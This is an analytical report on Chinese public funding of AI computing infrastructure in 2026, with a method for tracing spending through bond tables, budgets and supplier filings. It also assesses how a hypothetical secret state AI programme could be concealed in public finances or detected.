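On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. Government agencies were still drafting the plan, according to the Business Times' *China prepares 2 trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026) attributes the information to unnamed sources and reports that the agencies were working with state-owned companies. It names China Mobile, China Telecom and the private company Huawei as supporters. Udinmwen's *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (2026) reports that most of the chips would be Chinese.

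If the plan exists in this form, it is the closest thing to a concentrated programme in the public record. The sum is less dramatic than the headlines suggest, because it matches the official projection for data infrastructure from January 2025 and, at 400 billion yuan a year, is about 6% of the more than 7 trillion yuan that the planning agency expected the six networks and related fields to receive in 2026, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Because state-owned companies are involved, much of the money could come from their own revenue. The three telecoms operators' 81 billion yuan for 2026 would cover a fifth of the annual sum.

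Officials appear not to have confirmed the 2 trillion yuan by early December 2026, but the computing network itself had become firm policy. In July, Xinhua's article on the network, *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), quoted an expert's praise for "this plan" from Bloomberg's coverage. In September, Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) described a layout of eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones that pair computing with electricity supply. By then, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), the industry ministry had set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. The 250 billion yuan of special bonds for the six networks followed in October.

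The government has published a map and a capacity target, and the money comes through several existing channels. The target is 4.5 times the 2,185 exaflops that China had in June 2026. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 40% a year, far below the 177% of the previous 12 months. Capacity is easier to track than spending, but it cannot replace a budget, because the cost of an exaflop depends on the chips, the building and the power supply, and the total includes centres that private companies paid for.

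### Can computing replace property?

Officials justify this spending partly by citing growing demand. Chinese users and companies processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to Xinhua. Officials also argue that a national network will make better use of existing computing centres. Regions had mostly built these separately, with different technical standards, so some had spare capacity while customers elsewhere had to wait. One such network is centred on Zhengzhou, where more than 60,000 Chinese AI chips can process work from all over the country. CCTV reports that sharing work between centres raised the whole network from less than 50% of capacity to full load.

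CCTV also makes an economic case for the network, comparing it to high-speed rail and 5G. It expects the network to create on the order of a million jobs and increase demand for fibre-optic cable and AI servers. The argument appeals to local officials, probably because total investment is falling while high-tech investment is still growing.

Caixin's commentary *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (September 2026) describes local governments using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres. They hope these will replace property as an investment that produces growth, which then produces public revenue. Caixin calls this loop "a mirage" because AI and property differ in the jobs they create, their effect on consumer spending and whether they can pay for themselves.

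A computing centre can be full of customers and still do little for a city's budget, so strong demand for computing does not refute Caixin. Property supported local budgets through land sales, but a data centre needs little land and, once built, few workers. The official figures on use can also support Caixin's side. If the Zhengzhou network really ran at less than half of its capacity before the centres shared work, much of it was built before there were customers. China Telecom's 94% shows that a large national operator can fill its centres, but not that a county could fill one of its own.

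The length of the bonds is another reason for doubt. According to 曹's figures, more than 80% of the special bonds that local governments sold in the first half of 2026 run for ten years or longer. Ultra-long treasury bonds run for at least 20. Buildings and power lines last that long, but AI chips don't, so a city that buys chips with a 15-year bond will probably have to replace them at least twice before it has paid off the bond.

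Computing is also far too small to replace the revenue that local governments have lost from property. Their land revenue fell by about 650 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2026. The reported national plan would spend 400 billion yuan a year on computing centres, and only a fraction of that would come back to local governments as taxes, rent or profit.

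## What can be worked out from public records at the end of 2026

No public account gives a total for AI spending, so an analyst has to work up from individual records, such as a line in a bond table or a supplier's sales figures. This is slower than multiplying a national budget by an assumed AI share, but other people can check each step. How much can be traced this way depends on the project. In Shanghai, an analyst can trace 500 million yuan for the premises of what is almost certainly one of China's main state AI laboratories. For a computing centre in Jiujiang, Jiangxi province, most of the chain of records is missing.

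### The records and what they yield

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a project or organisation and collect all of its names, including abbreviations.
2. Find a record that mentions it, and note who pays, who receives, how much and when, and whether the sum is planned, paid out or spent.
3. Look for the same project in the records of the next body that handles the money.
4. Where two records describe the same money, keep the one closest to the final purchase.
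5. Mark any missing step as a gap instead of filling it with an average.

| Record | What it yields | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bond project table | Project, type, supervising department, amount | Equipment, builder, date of spending |
| Project approval | Project code, purpose, list of works | Whether the work went ahead |
| Tender or award notice | Buyer, goods, price, winning supplier | Secret purchases and private contracts |
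| Rating report | Debts, main projects and subsidies of a company that sells bonds | Companies without bonds |
| Filing by a listed supplier | Revenue, profit margins, dependence on large customers | Customers' names |
| Local policy document | Subsidy rates and limits | Total paid |
| Departmental final accounts | Planned and actual spending by code | Recipients |
| Audit report | Idle, diverted or misreported money | Projects outside the auditors' sample |

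Policy documents are most useful for setting upper limits on spending. Qingdao offers companies vouchers for up to 20% of what they pay for computing, according to China Information News (2026), a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics. The vouchers are capped at 1 million yuan per company, or 5 million for developers of large AI models. Customers have bought just over 130 million yuan of computing through the city's trading platform, so vouchers for those purchases could have cost at most about 26 million yuan. The actual cost was probably lower, because some buyers will have reached the cap or never applied. The citywide total could be higher, because companies can also buy computing elsewhere.

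### A laboratory with two names

Shanghai's bond table for 2026 lists about 55 billion yuan for 84 projects. Line 17 is 500 million yuan for "permanent premises for Pujiang Laboratory", a project classed as "technology" and supervised by the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. The money comes from a general bond, which the government repays from taxes and records in the general public budget. A research laboratory would have difficulty earning the income that a special bond requires.

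Pujiang Laboratory is almost certainly the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an online directory entry, lists Pujiang Laboratory as the Shanghai laboratory's official name but cites no source. OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* lists a scientist at the Shanghai laboratory with an email address at pjlab.org.cn, where "PJ" fits "Pujiang". The commission that supervises the new premises also runs a grant programme with the Shanghai laboratory. An official document that used both names would confirm the link.

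The line matters because this is the kind of state-backed laboratory that MERICS's *Profile* describes as a frontrunner in China's development of advanced AI. In February 2026 the laboratory released a science model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

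A keyword search would miss the Pujiang Laboratory entry, because none of the 84 entries contains the Chinese words for "artificial intelligence", "intelligent", "computing" or "data". Filtering by type produces two "technology" projects: 500 million yuan for Pujiang Laboratory and 350 million yuan for a campus of Lingang Laboratory. Neither entry includes the laboratory's field, so only a reader who already knows of Pujiang Laboratory would recognise the 500 million yuan as support for AI.

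Searching by name can also produce false matches. Pujiang is another name for the river that runs through Shanghai, and the same table lists 1.29 billion yuan for the "New Pujiang project", which also received bond money in 2025. There is no sign that the project is connected to the laboratory, but an analyst who assumed it was would raise the total from 500 million to 1.79 billion yuan.

Other technology spending in the table has equally unhelpful labels. Three "industrialisation projects", including New Pujiang, receive 4.44 billion yuan in total. Another 1.62 billion yuan pays for land in a chip industry park, and the table classes it as "land reserve", the same label it gives to plots for urban renewal.

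### From the laboratory to the city's accounts

The accounts of the supervising department, the science commission, show that at the start of 2025 it planned to spend 4.91 billion yuan from the general public budget, but it spent 9.39 billion. The commission attributes the difference to national major projects and matching local money, which entered its budget during the year. It spent 483 million yuan on laboratories and their facilities and 1.8 billion on "transfer and diffusion of research results", though it had planned to spend nothing on either.

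Most of the money was probably in the city's plan from the beginning, and the city assigned it to the commission later. Shanghai's city-level final accounts show that the city as a whole planned to spend 1.64 billion yuan on laboratories and spent 1.62 billion. Its total spending on science and technology was 32.3 billion yuan, 14% below the plan. Without these city-level figures, a reader might suspect a large unannounced programme.

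Neither set of accounts lists the laboratories that received the money, so Pujiang Laboratory could have received most of the commission's 483 million yuan or none of it. The commission's own tenders are unlikely to show chip purchases, because it passes nearly all of its money on to others. In 2025 it signed procurement contracts worth only 90 million yuan, of which less than 1 million was for goods. An analyst looking for chip purchases would have to search for tenders under both of the laboratory's names.

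The AI label does appear on some much smaller sums. In April 2025 the commission and the laboratory published a call for research proposals on "general AI large models". Its topics include how robots can teach themselves new skills and how models can keep learning as conditions change. Each of these two topics can have up to two projects, with 500,000 yuan per project in the first phase. A search for "artificial intelligence" would find these grants but miss premises that cost a thousand times as much as one grant.

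Recruitment notices provide another clue. The laboratory's notice for 2026 graduates offers more than 100 positions and promises access to a very large computing cluster and work on national major projects. It also mentions research investment on the scale of 100 million yuan or more, but gives no period, and recruiters have an incentive to make the resources sound impressive. The notice is decent evidence that the cluster exists, but it does not show who owns the chips or who paid for them.

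Public records show planned funding of at least 500 million yuan for the laboratory's premises in 2026. Its computing costs are unknown and could well be larger.

### A computing centre in Jiujiang

The Poyang Lake computing centre in Jiujiang is easier to recognise because its name describes its purpose. *九江加速算电协同深度融合* (Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin, 2026) describes it as the first centre in Jiangxi built for AI computing. The article promotes the city's electricity and computing industries and covers only part of the chain.

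| Stage | Record that would document it | What Zhang and Xu report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Planning agency's decision | Gap: no project code, date or approved cost |
| Financing | Bond table, fund accounts, loan records | A city fund of 2 billion yuan has paid out 1.085 billion, mainly for electricity and computing infrastructure |
| Purchase | Award notice or supplier's filing | Gap: no supplier, number of chips or price |
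| Operation | Operator's accounts | The centre is running entirely on renewable electricity. Gap: no operator, revenue or rate of use |
| Support for users | Subsidy rules and payments | The city subsidises computing and electricity. Gap: no rates or totals |

The 1.085 billion yuan could be higher or lower than the centre's actual cost. Some of the money may have gone to power projects or other computing facilities, so the centre may have received much less. If the fund paid for only part of the centre and banks lent the rest, the centre may have cost much more. Zhang and Xu do not say how much the fund put into the centre, or whether it bought shares or made loans.

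An approval would help with the first gap. In 2024, for example, the planning agency of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, approved a data platform for the Zhangjiang technology zone. The approval gives the project a code, identifies the body in charge and lists the software to be developed. If an analyst had a code like this for the Jiujiang centre, they could look for the centre in bond tables and tenders even if its name had changed.

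The operator's name would be even more useful. If a state-owned telecoms operator runs the centre, the operator's capital expenditure probably already includes the cost. If a local state company runs it, the company might have a rating report that lists the centre among its main projects. If a private company runs it, the public contribution could be limited to the fund's stake and the subsidies.

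Jiujiang's figures also need some caution. In the debt case that the authorities published in September 2026, a company in the city falsely reported repaying 1 billion yuan. Nothing connects that company with the computing centre, but the case shows that a figure from the city can be badly wrong even after officials have reported it to higher levels of government.

### Looking for the purchase in suppliers' filings

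When the buyer publishes nothing, the sale may still appear in the seller's accounts. Hongjing Technology, a listed company that used to build smart-city systems for governments and businesses, began supplying computing equipment in 2023. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange asked detailed questions about the change, which the company's accountants, Huaxing Certified Public Accountants (2025), answered in *关于宏景科技股份有限公司申请向特定对象发行股票的审核问询函的回复*.

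Hongjing's smart-city revenue fell from 746 million yuan in 2022 to 192 million in 2024. Huaxing attributes this partly to strained local budgets and the central government's checks on local debt. Hongjing's computing revenue rose from 116 million yuan in 2023 to 466 million in 2024, then to 1.33 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Its computing costs in 2024 were about 407 million yuan, which gives a rough idea of what it paid for the equipment.

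The filing does not name the customer that supplied 84% of the computing revenue in 2024, referring to it only as "Company X". Huaxing describes it as a leading builder and operator of computing centres, with contracts worth more than 10 billion yuan with AI developers, cloud companies and telecoms operators. The filing is good evidence that someone bought the equipment, but it does not show where the equipment went or whether public money paid for it.

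Huaxing also names 13 listed companies in the same business. Twelve of them published their computing revenue for the first half of 2025, which totaled 7.1 billion yuan. Many of their customers are private, so the total doesn't measure public spending. The total can also count the same servers more than once, since one company may sell a server to another that rents it out. The filing also gives two figures for Hongjing's own revenue in those six months, 993 million yuan in one table and 1.08 billion in another.

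When Hongjing sells servers, it records all the revenue on delivery, but if it keeps the servers and sells their computing power, it records the revenue month by month. Two identical centres can therefore have very different sales figures in the year they open.

### The undisclosed remainder since 2018

Project records may never reveal secret spending, so Acharya and Arnold also looked at the undisclosed remainder of the science and technology budget. In 2018 this was 308.8 billion yuan, or 37% of the 832.7 billion total. By 2025 the total had risen by 45%, to 1,206.2 billion yuan, but Liu's report of the 2025 figures does not include the individual items needed to calculate the remainder.

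If the share were still 37%, the remainder for 2025 would be about 447 billion yuan. This figure only illustrates the scale, because it assumes the share that the calculation is supposed to find. The ministry may now itemise more or less of its spending than before. A share of 10% would give 121 billion yuan, and a share of 50% would give 603 billion.

Shanghai's city-level accounts for 2025 do give both the total and the items:

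| Science and technology spending | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Technical research and development | 17.37 |
| Basic research | 8.84 |
| Applied research | 3.44 |
| Conditions and services | 1.04 |
| Popular science | 0.63 |
| Social science | 0.50 |
| Other | 0.29 |
| Administration | 0.11 |
| Exchanges | 0.03 |
| Major projects | 0.01 |
| Sum of the items | 32.26 |
| Published total | 32.26 |
| Undisclosed remainder | 0 |

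The zero matters because local governments accounted for most of the national remainder in 2018. It also bears on whether miscellaneous spending explains that remainder. The eight items that Acharya and Arnold name in the national figures do not include "major projects" or "other". Leaving those two out of Shanghai's figures would create a remainder of less than 1%, far below 37%. But Shanghai is a single city, its districts keep separate accounts, and the figures are seven years newer. The comparison justifies repeating the calculation for more provinces but is too limited to reject the 2018 estimate.

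Spending can also be opaque when the remainder is zero. One line, "transfer and diffusion of research results", accounts for 17.3 billion yuan, or 54% of the total. The science commission spent 1.8 billion of this, so other parts of the city government spent the remaining 15.5 billion. The accounts do not break the line down further, and it could easily include support for AI companies.

Some relevant spending may be recorded outside the science and technology category. Shanghai planned to spend 14.0 billion yuan under "manufacturing" in 2025 and spent 39.6 billion. The extra 25.6 billion yuan equals nearly four-fifths of the city's science and technology spending. It could include support for chip factories, but the heading is broad enough to cover almost any industry.

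### Common errors

| Error | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the same money twice | Adding the laboratory's bond to the city's spending on its premises | Too high |
| Taking a plan for spending | Using the commission's budget instead of its final accounts | Too high or too low |
| Trusting an AI label | Counting a whole mapping programme as AI | Too high |
| Searching only for AI labels | Missing Pujiang Laboratory | Too low |
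| Matching names alone | Including the New Pujiang project | Too high |
| Misreading units | Mixing tables in units of 10,000 yuan and 100 million yuan | Wrong by a factor of 10,000 |

Double counting is especially easy with government accounts because each level's total includes the level below. The science commission's 9.4 billion yuan is part of Shanghai's 32.3 billion, which is part of the national 1,206.2 billion. The laboratory's 500 million yuan could also appear in the bond table, the city's spending and a construction company's revenue.

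Planned sums can mislead on a much larger scale. China Information News reports that Wuhu, a national computing hub in Anhui province, has attracted 15 major projects from Huawei, Douyin, the three telecoms operators and others, with a total investment of more than 270 billion yuan. The companies cannot have spent all of this already. At the end of 2025, Anhui had 48 exaflops of AI computing capacity, about 70% of it (34 exaflops) in Wuhu. If that capacity had cost 270 billion yuan, the 2,185 exaflops that China had in June 2026 would have cost more than 17 trillion yuan at the same price per exaflop. The official projection for all data infrastructure is 2 trillion yuan over five years. Even if the capacity figures use somewhat different measures, most of the 270 billion must be future investment, and part of it will come from private companies.

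Official plans can also overstate what the government later spends. Liu reported at mid-year that the central government planned to spend 398.1 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025, an increase of 10%. It spent 387.7 billion, an increase of about 7% from the same base.

The last main error is to treat everything labelled AI as AI spending. The approval for the Zhangjiang data platform mentions natural language processing and deep learning, but the platform's purpose is to help officials attract investment and serve companies. It includes a store of business data, a reporting system and a three-dimensional map. An analyst might reasonably count the language software as AI, but not the whole project.

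AI spending is harder to separate out in Shanghai's city planning. The Shanghai Planning and Natural Resources Bureau's *关于印发《上海城市空间治理领域人工智能应用暨量子城市空间智能建设工作实施方案（2026—2027年）》的通知* (2025) sets out an AI programme for managing the city. The programme includes work that is clearly AI, such as adapting models to planning data, but also a three-dimensional grid of the whole city, which planners could use without any AI. Both carry the AI label, so dividing the spending fairly between them would require a budget for each task.

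### How much confidence the records allow

As Acharya and Arnold did for 2018, an analyst at the end of 2026 can attach a separate level of confidence to each finding.

| Confidence | What can be inferred | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High | Public bodies and state-owned companies are putting more money into AI computing | Operators' investment plans and results, and the inclusion of computing in new bond funding |
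| High | AI labels miss some important public spending | Shanghai's bond table |
| Middle | The amount in 2026 is between tens and hundreds of billions of yuan, if investment by state-owned companies counts | Operators' accounts and the reported national plan |
| Low | The exact total, or AI's share of the science and technology budget | Incomplete records and assumed shares |

The direction of public spending is clear for computing but less clear for research budgets. In Shanghai, city-level spending on laboratories rose by 29% in 2025, while total science and technology spending fell by 9%. A falling total can therefore hide growth in the areas most relevant to AI.

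A rough estimate of public spending on AI depends mainly on the three telecoms operators. They planned to invest 81 billion yuan in computing in 2026, and even if only half of that were for AI, it would come to about 40 billion. The reported national plan for AI data centres would average 400 billion yuan a year, though some of that money may be private. These two figures give a reasonable working range, but the upper is ten times the lower. The range also leaves out research grants and investment funds, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude, and the true total could fall outside it.

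To calculate an exact total, an analyst would need the missing information on what the Shanghai laboratory spends on computing and on who paid for and operates the Jiujiang centre. The analyst would then have to repeat the work for every other laboratory and centre in the country.

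## Where a concentrated AI programme could escape notice

Tracing individual projects only works for spending that leaves public records, and a government that wanted to keep an AI programme secret would try to leave as few as possible. Its chances of success would depend on how much money each funding channel can absorb, how many people handle that money and what they have to publish.

### An invented programme of 100 billion yuan a year

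In this invented example, the central government starts a secret programme to build advanced AI and gives it 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) a year. Of that, 60 billion goes to chips and other computing equipment, 20 billion to buildings and power supply, and 20 billion to salaries, research and running costs. The programme is concentrated, meaning that it is a single, centrally directed effort rather than many separate local and company projects.

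The programme would cost more than the 81 billion yuan that the three state telecoms operators planned to invest in computing in 2026, but it is small relative to China's public finances. It equals about 0.07% of GDP, 2.3% of the 2026 quota for special-purpose bonds, 7.7% of that year's ultra-long special treasury bonds, and about a third of the 308.8 billion yuan undisclosed remainder that Acharya and Arnold calculated for 2018.

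At these percentages, a reader could easily overlook the programme in a large total. That does not mean the money is available, because most of each total already pays for something else. The programme would also be much harder to notice under "municipal works and industrial parks", the largest field, than under "new infrastructure", where it would dwarf everything else that special bonds pay for.

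| Channel | Size in 2026 (billion yuan) | Programme's share | Who would handle the money | Main traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central defence budget | 1,910 | 5% | Military leaders and a few finance officials | One published total |
| Central science and technology budget | 426 | 23% | Finance and science officials, heads of laboratories | A published total, possibly a larger undisclosed remainder |
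| Ultra-long special treasury bonds | 1,300 | 8% | Central planners, local officials, builders | Totals for batches of projects |
| Special-purpose bonds | 4,400 | 2% | Officials, accountants and lawyers in each province | Project papers, bond tables, ratings |
| Government investment funds | About 620 | 16% | Fund managers and other investors | Company registrations |
| Three telecoms operators | 260 | 39% | Managers and company auditors | A jump in total investment |
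| LGFVs | No reliable annual figure | – | City officials and banks | Accounts, if the company sells bonds |

The figure for investment funds is the yearly average over the decade that Beraja and colleagues studied. The last two columns are judgements about how each channel works.

Special bonds could hide the most spending, but they also require the most paperwork. 贺 and 郭 report that provinces sold more than 1.1 trillion yuan of new special bonds in the first quarter of 2026, for over 10,000 projects. Excluding bonds without project papers, the average is at most about 93 million yuan per project. Special bonds cannot pay for salaries or running costs, so they could cover no more than 80 billion yuan of the programme. Covering that much would take about 860 projects of average size every year. If ten officials, accountants and lawyers worked on each project, more than 8,000 people would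 handle part of the programme, although few of them would need to know its purpose.

Repayment would be another problem, because a secret laboratory has no paying customers and the projects would earn nothing. After five years, local governments would owe 400 billion yuan and pay about 9 billion a year in interest, at a rate of 2.3%. The central government would have to compensate them, and would then have to hide that payment too.

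Ultra-long treasury bonds avoid this difficulty because the central government owes the debt. The published figures are also less detailed. If planners had added 25 billion yuan for the secret programme to some of the 336 projects in the April 2026 batch, the average per project would have risen from 645 million yuan to about 720 million, and outsiders who saw only the totals would have had no reason to be suspicious. But local authorities receive most of the money from these bonds, so the programme would still involve many of the same builders and officials.

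Hiding the programme among the investment funds would require an unusually large new fund. The Big Fund for the chip industry raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase and aimed for 201 billion in its second, according to Ebrahimi. In less than three and a half years, the secret programme would spend as much as both phases combined. A fund that bought shares would also normally appear in company registrations.

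The listed telecoms operators are the least suitable channel in the table. An extra 100 billion yuan would raise their total investment by 39%. To keep the total unchanged, they would have to cut non-computing investment by more than half, and customers would soon notice the phone network getting worse. An LGFV could borrow from banks without leaving a public record, but the central government has spent three years closing these companies. A bank would also want to know how such large loans would be repaid.

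### What the state may legally withhold

China's secrecy rules make concealment much easier. Article 14 of the National People's Congress' *Budget Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018) requires governments and their departments to publish their budgets and final accounts within 20 days of approval, and to publish information about procurement. The article's last paragraph forbids publishing any of this if it involves state secrets. A secret programme could therefore legally have no public budget, departmental accounts or tenders.

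The exemption applies only to publication. Article 4 requires all government revenue and spending to be in the budget, and Article 13 prohibits spending that the budget does not list. If officials follow the law, the 100 billion yuan has to be somewhere in the approved budgets. This is of limited help to an outside analyst, because Article 14 does not require the government to publish the amount it withholds. The budget requirement also covers only government spending, so a state-owned enterprise that buys chips with its own revenue does not have to list the purchase.

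The State Council's implementing rules, *中华人民共和国预算法实施条例* (2020), require departments to publish their spending down to the most detailed level of the functional classification. The rules count the armed forces as a department, yet the central budget reports defence as a single sum. The rules also require the central government to publish earmarked transfers by region and project, but general transfers only by region. General transfers could therefore hide a lot of money, but local officials decide how to use it, so these transfers are poorly suited to a centrally directed programme.

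Published budgets are also fairly new in China. Before 2005, delegates to the National People's Congress had to keep the draft budget secret and hand it back after the session, as Li Xiaohui explains in *构建公开透明的预算制度*. The Ministry of Finance published the main central budget tables promptly for the first time in March 2009. Officials who remember the old practice may not find it strange to keep a large sum secret.

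The defence budget is the most obvious place where a concentrated AI programme could go unnoticed. *Ten-year review of China's defence budget* (Su and Liang, 2023) gives the official figure for 2023 as 1.55 trillion yuan. By 2026 it had reached 1.91 trillion, an average increase of about 120 billion a year, which is more than the whole programme would need. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) had to use a breakdown from 2020, the last that China had submitted to the United Nations, in which equipment made up 37.2% of spending. If that share still held in 2026, the equipment budget would be about 710 billion yuan, and the programme would take up a seventh of it. The armed forces would have to give up some ships or aircraft, but outsiders might not learn of the decision for years.

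The programme would be harder to hide in the central science budget than the comparison with the undisclosed remainder suggests. By Acharya and Arnold's figures, only 88 billion yuan of the 2018 remainder was central spending, so the programme would not have fitted into it. The rest was local, so the central government would need the cooperation of many provinces to use it, and Shanghai's city-level accounts for 2025 have no remainder.

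A programme could also hide purchases by making them through unlisted companies. Ebrahimi could not collect enough data to measure purchases of shares in Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, although it is China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. If researchers cannot follow investment in such an important company, they would have little chance of following it in an obscure one set up for a secret purpose. The telecoms operators' unlisted parent groups could also make purchases.

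The best plan for secrecy would probably combine these channels. The armed forces could pay the researchers, an unlisted state-owned enterprise could buy the chips, and local governments could put up the buildings as "industrial park infrastructure". If the 14 provinces that approve their own bond projects shared the construction equally, each would spend about 1.4 billion yuan a year, close to the amount Shanghai's 2026 bond table lists for the New Pujiang project alone. Only a small group at the centre would need to know that the parts belonged to one programme.

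### What could expose it

The programme would be much harder to keep secret if it used local bonds for more than buildings. The accountants, rating agencies and investors who examine the bonds mainly want to know whether the borrower can repay them, so they would ask why a laboratory had no income even if they never asked about its purpose.

Auditors would be a serious threat to a secret programme that a province ran on its own. The hidden-debt case in Weinan involved only 100 million yuan, a thousandth of the hypothetical programme's annual budget. But if the central leadership had approved the programme, state auditors who found it would have good reason not to publish their findings, because they work for the same government that would be keeping it secret.

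Buying chips would be harder to disguise. The 12 listed equipment suppliers with published figures earned 7.1 billion yuan from computing in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the programme would buy more than four times their combined annual sales. It would have to go to the largest manufacturers and take a noticeable share of their output. Other customers, some of which publish accounts, would then have to wait longer or pay more. Huawei, the best-known Chinese supplier of AI chips, is not listed, so its sales might reveal less than those of a company such as Enflame.

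Power use is also difficult to hide. AI data centres cost roughly $30–50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. At that price, the 80 billion yuan for equipment and construction would add about 200 to 400 megawatts of capacity a year, enough to draw as much power as a city of several hundred thousand people. Centres of this size need substations, transmission lines and large cooling systems, all of which commercial satellites can photograph. Dividing the chips among many sites would make each site less conspicuous, but training a single model across distant sites is slower and harder.

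However, a satellite image cannot show who is using the chips. China is openly building a national computing network, and a secret centre might look like the others. To find it, an analyst would have to estimate the capacity of all visible centres and compare it with what known operators report. The errors in this estimate could easily be larger than the programme in its first year, although a gap of one or two gigawatts after five years would be harder to attribute to error.

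The programme's staff could also reveal its existence. If half of the 20 billion yuan for salaries, research and running costs went on pay averaging 1 million yuan a person, the programme would employ 10,000 people. Many would be experienced researchers whose former colleagues would notice if they stopped publishing. To stay secret, the programme would also have to recruit without advertising its computing resources. The Shanghai AI laboratory's notice for graduates mentioned its very large computing cluster because that attracts good applicants.

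### Clutter and secrecy

A province may publish all its projects, but the total is hard to work out when there are thousands of them, with vague labels, several lenders and changing budgets. The central government can hide spending by publishing a large figure and declining to explain it. An analyst with enough time and staff could sort through much of the local records, but could not break down the defence budget from public documents.

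A concentrated programme would be harder to hide among local financing vehicles and special bonds than scattered spending, which nobody has to coordinate. The organisers would have to collect money from hundreds of projects and pool it to buy chips, and each transfer would create another record and involve more people. Local officials also like to advertise AI projects, and those whose careers may benefit from attracting AI investment have little reason to keep it secret. Wuxi's bond for a token factory became public as the first of its kind in the country, and Jiujiang promoted its computing centre in the press.

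A secret line in the central budget involves fewer people and gives the leadership more control. On financial grounds alone, it is the better choice for a single programme. This does not mean such a line exists for AI, and the published defence total would be the same whether or not it did.

The state could also build the computing centres openly and hide only what it uses them for. The reported 2 trillion yuan plan for AI data centres would provide good cover. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the state planning agency wants to join scattered facilities into one network by 2028. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it. The plan would spend 400 billion yuan a year, so a secret programme that reserved a fifth of the network would have the 80 billion a year it needed for computing centres. All of that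 spending could appear in official plans and company accounts.

Only the remaining 20 billion yuan, about 1% of the defence budget, would then have to be hidden. This is a more plausible way to conceal a large AI programme than inventing 860 local projects a year. The operators' income could still reveal it. China Telecom's AI computing capacity is almost fully used, so a secret user would displace paying customers. If the state paid less than those customers did, the company's revenue would grow more slowly than its capacity. If the state paid the full price, revenue would no longer reveal the programme.

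### Three past attempts at secrecy or inference

The United States hid a programme of similar size during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project initially used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In 1944 Congress approved a further $800 million, worth roughly $12 billion today, under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. She searched both chambers' debate records and found no questions about the item.

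The Manhattan Project's workers and sites made people suspicious. Patterson (1945), the US Under Secretary of War, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the money had come from the Army Corps of Engineers and the "expediting production" funds. The project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and it was struggling to find enough labour. Members of Congress had heard about it from their constituents, who passed on rumours of great waste. Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation after the army refused to let him visit a site.

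Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, housing and roads. The army could reveal these ordinary costs without explaining what the plants produced. China could likewise publish the cost of a computing centre's land, offices and power lines without disclosing the centre's purpose.

The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. It also led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014). Many people therefore knew that something large was going on, but they could not learn what it was from the budget. Wartime censorship helped keep the secret, and China's government also has considerable control over the press. However, large sites like the one in Tennessee are harder to hide now than in 1944, because satellite images are sold commercially.

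American estimates of Soviet defence spending show how far wrong a careful outside analysis can be. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because Soviet weapons cost much more in roubles than its analysts had assumed.

Later work kept the higher figures but still left a wide range. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put Soviet defence spending in 1977 at 53–58 billion roubles under an American definition and 58–63 billion under a broader one. The agencies had also misjudged when growth slowed, and took about a decade to settle the date. By 1986 they agreed that the slowdown had begun in 1974, not 1976, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

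The CIA's original error equalled about 5% of Soviet output, some 70 times the hypothetical programme's share of China's GDP. The case also suggests that counting physical objects can be more reliable than estimating their cost. An analyst looking for a secret AI programme would probably learn more from the number of chips and their electricity use than from estimates of what the state paid for them.

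Estimates of Chinese military spending have similar limits. A SIPRI researcher once put the institute's estimates at a little over 50% above China's official defence budget, with a substantial margin of error, and was very sceptical of claims that the true figure was double the official one. SIPRI's estimate included a large sum for military research. Adding such a sum is a sensible way to correct for military spending recorded under civilian headings, but it may miss money that appears in no published account.

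If the 50% adjustment still applied in 2026, it would be about 950 billion yuan. An error of just over a tenth in that adjustment would be as large as the whole invented programme. This only illustrates the scale, because SIPRI published a new estimate for China in 2021 and keeps revising its data. SIPRI warns in *Sources and methods* that the revisions can be extensive. The figures in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, 2026) replaced all of SIPRI's earlier military spending data. An analyst who compared an old estimate with a new one could mistake a change of method for a secret increase in spending.

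### False alarms

An analyst looking for a secret programme can also find one that does not exist. Chinese local governments often start similar projects at the same time because they respond to the same public signals. After the Politburo called for investment in computing and five other networks in April 2026, a city had good reason to propose a computing centre, or to describe an existing project as one. Fifty cities could do this within a few months without a secret order.

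A policy's name can make such projects look more unified than they are. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) reports that China had never before brought its biggest infrastructure projects under a single programme. Only one of the six networks is for computing, and the money comes from government bonds, policy banks, companies and private investors. The projects are centrally coordinated, but their purpose is to build infrastructure for many users, so the investment as a whole is not a concentrated AI programme.

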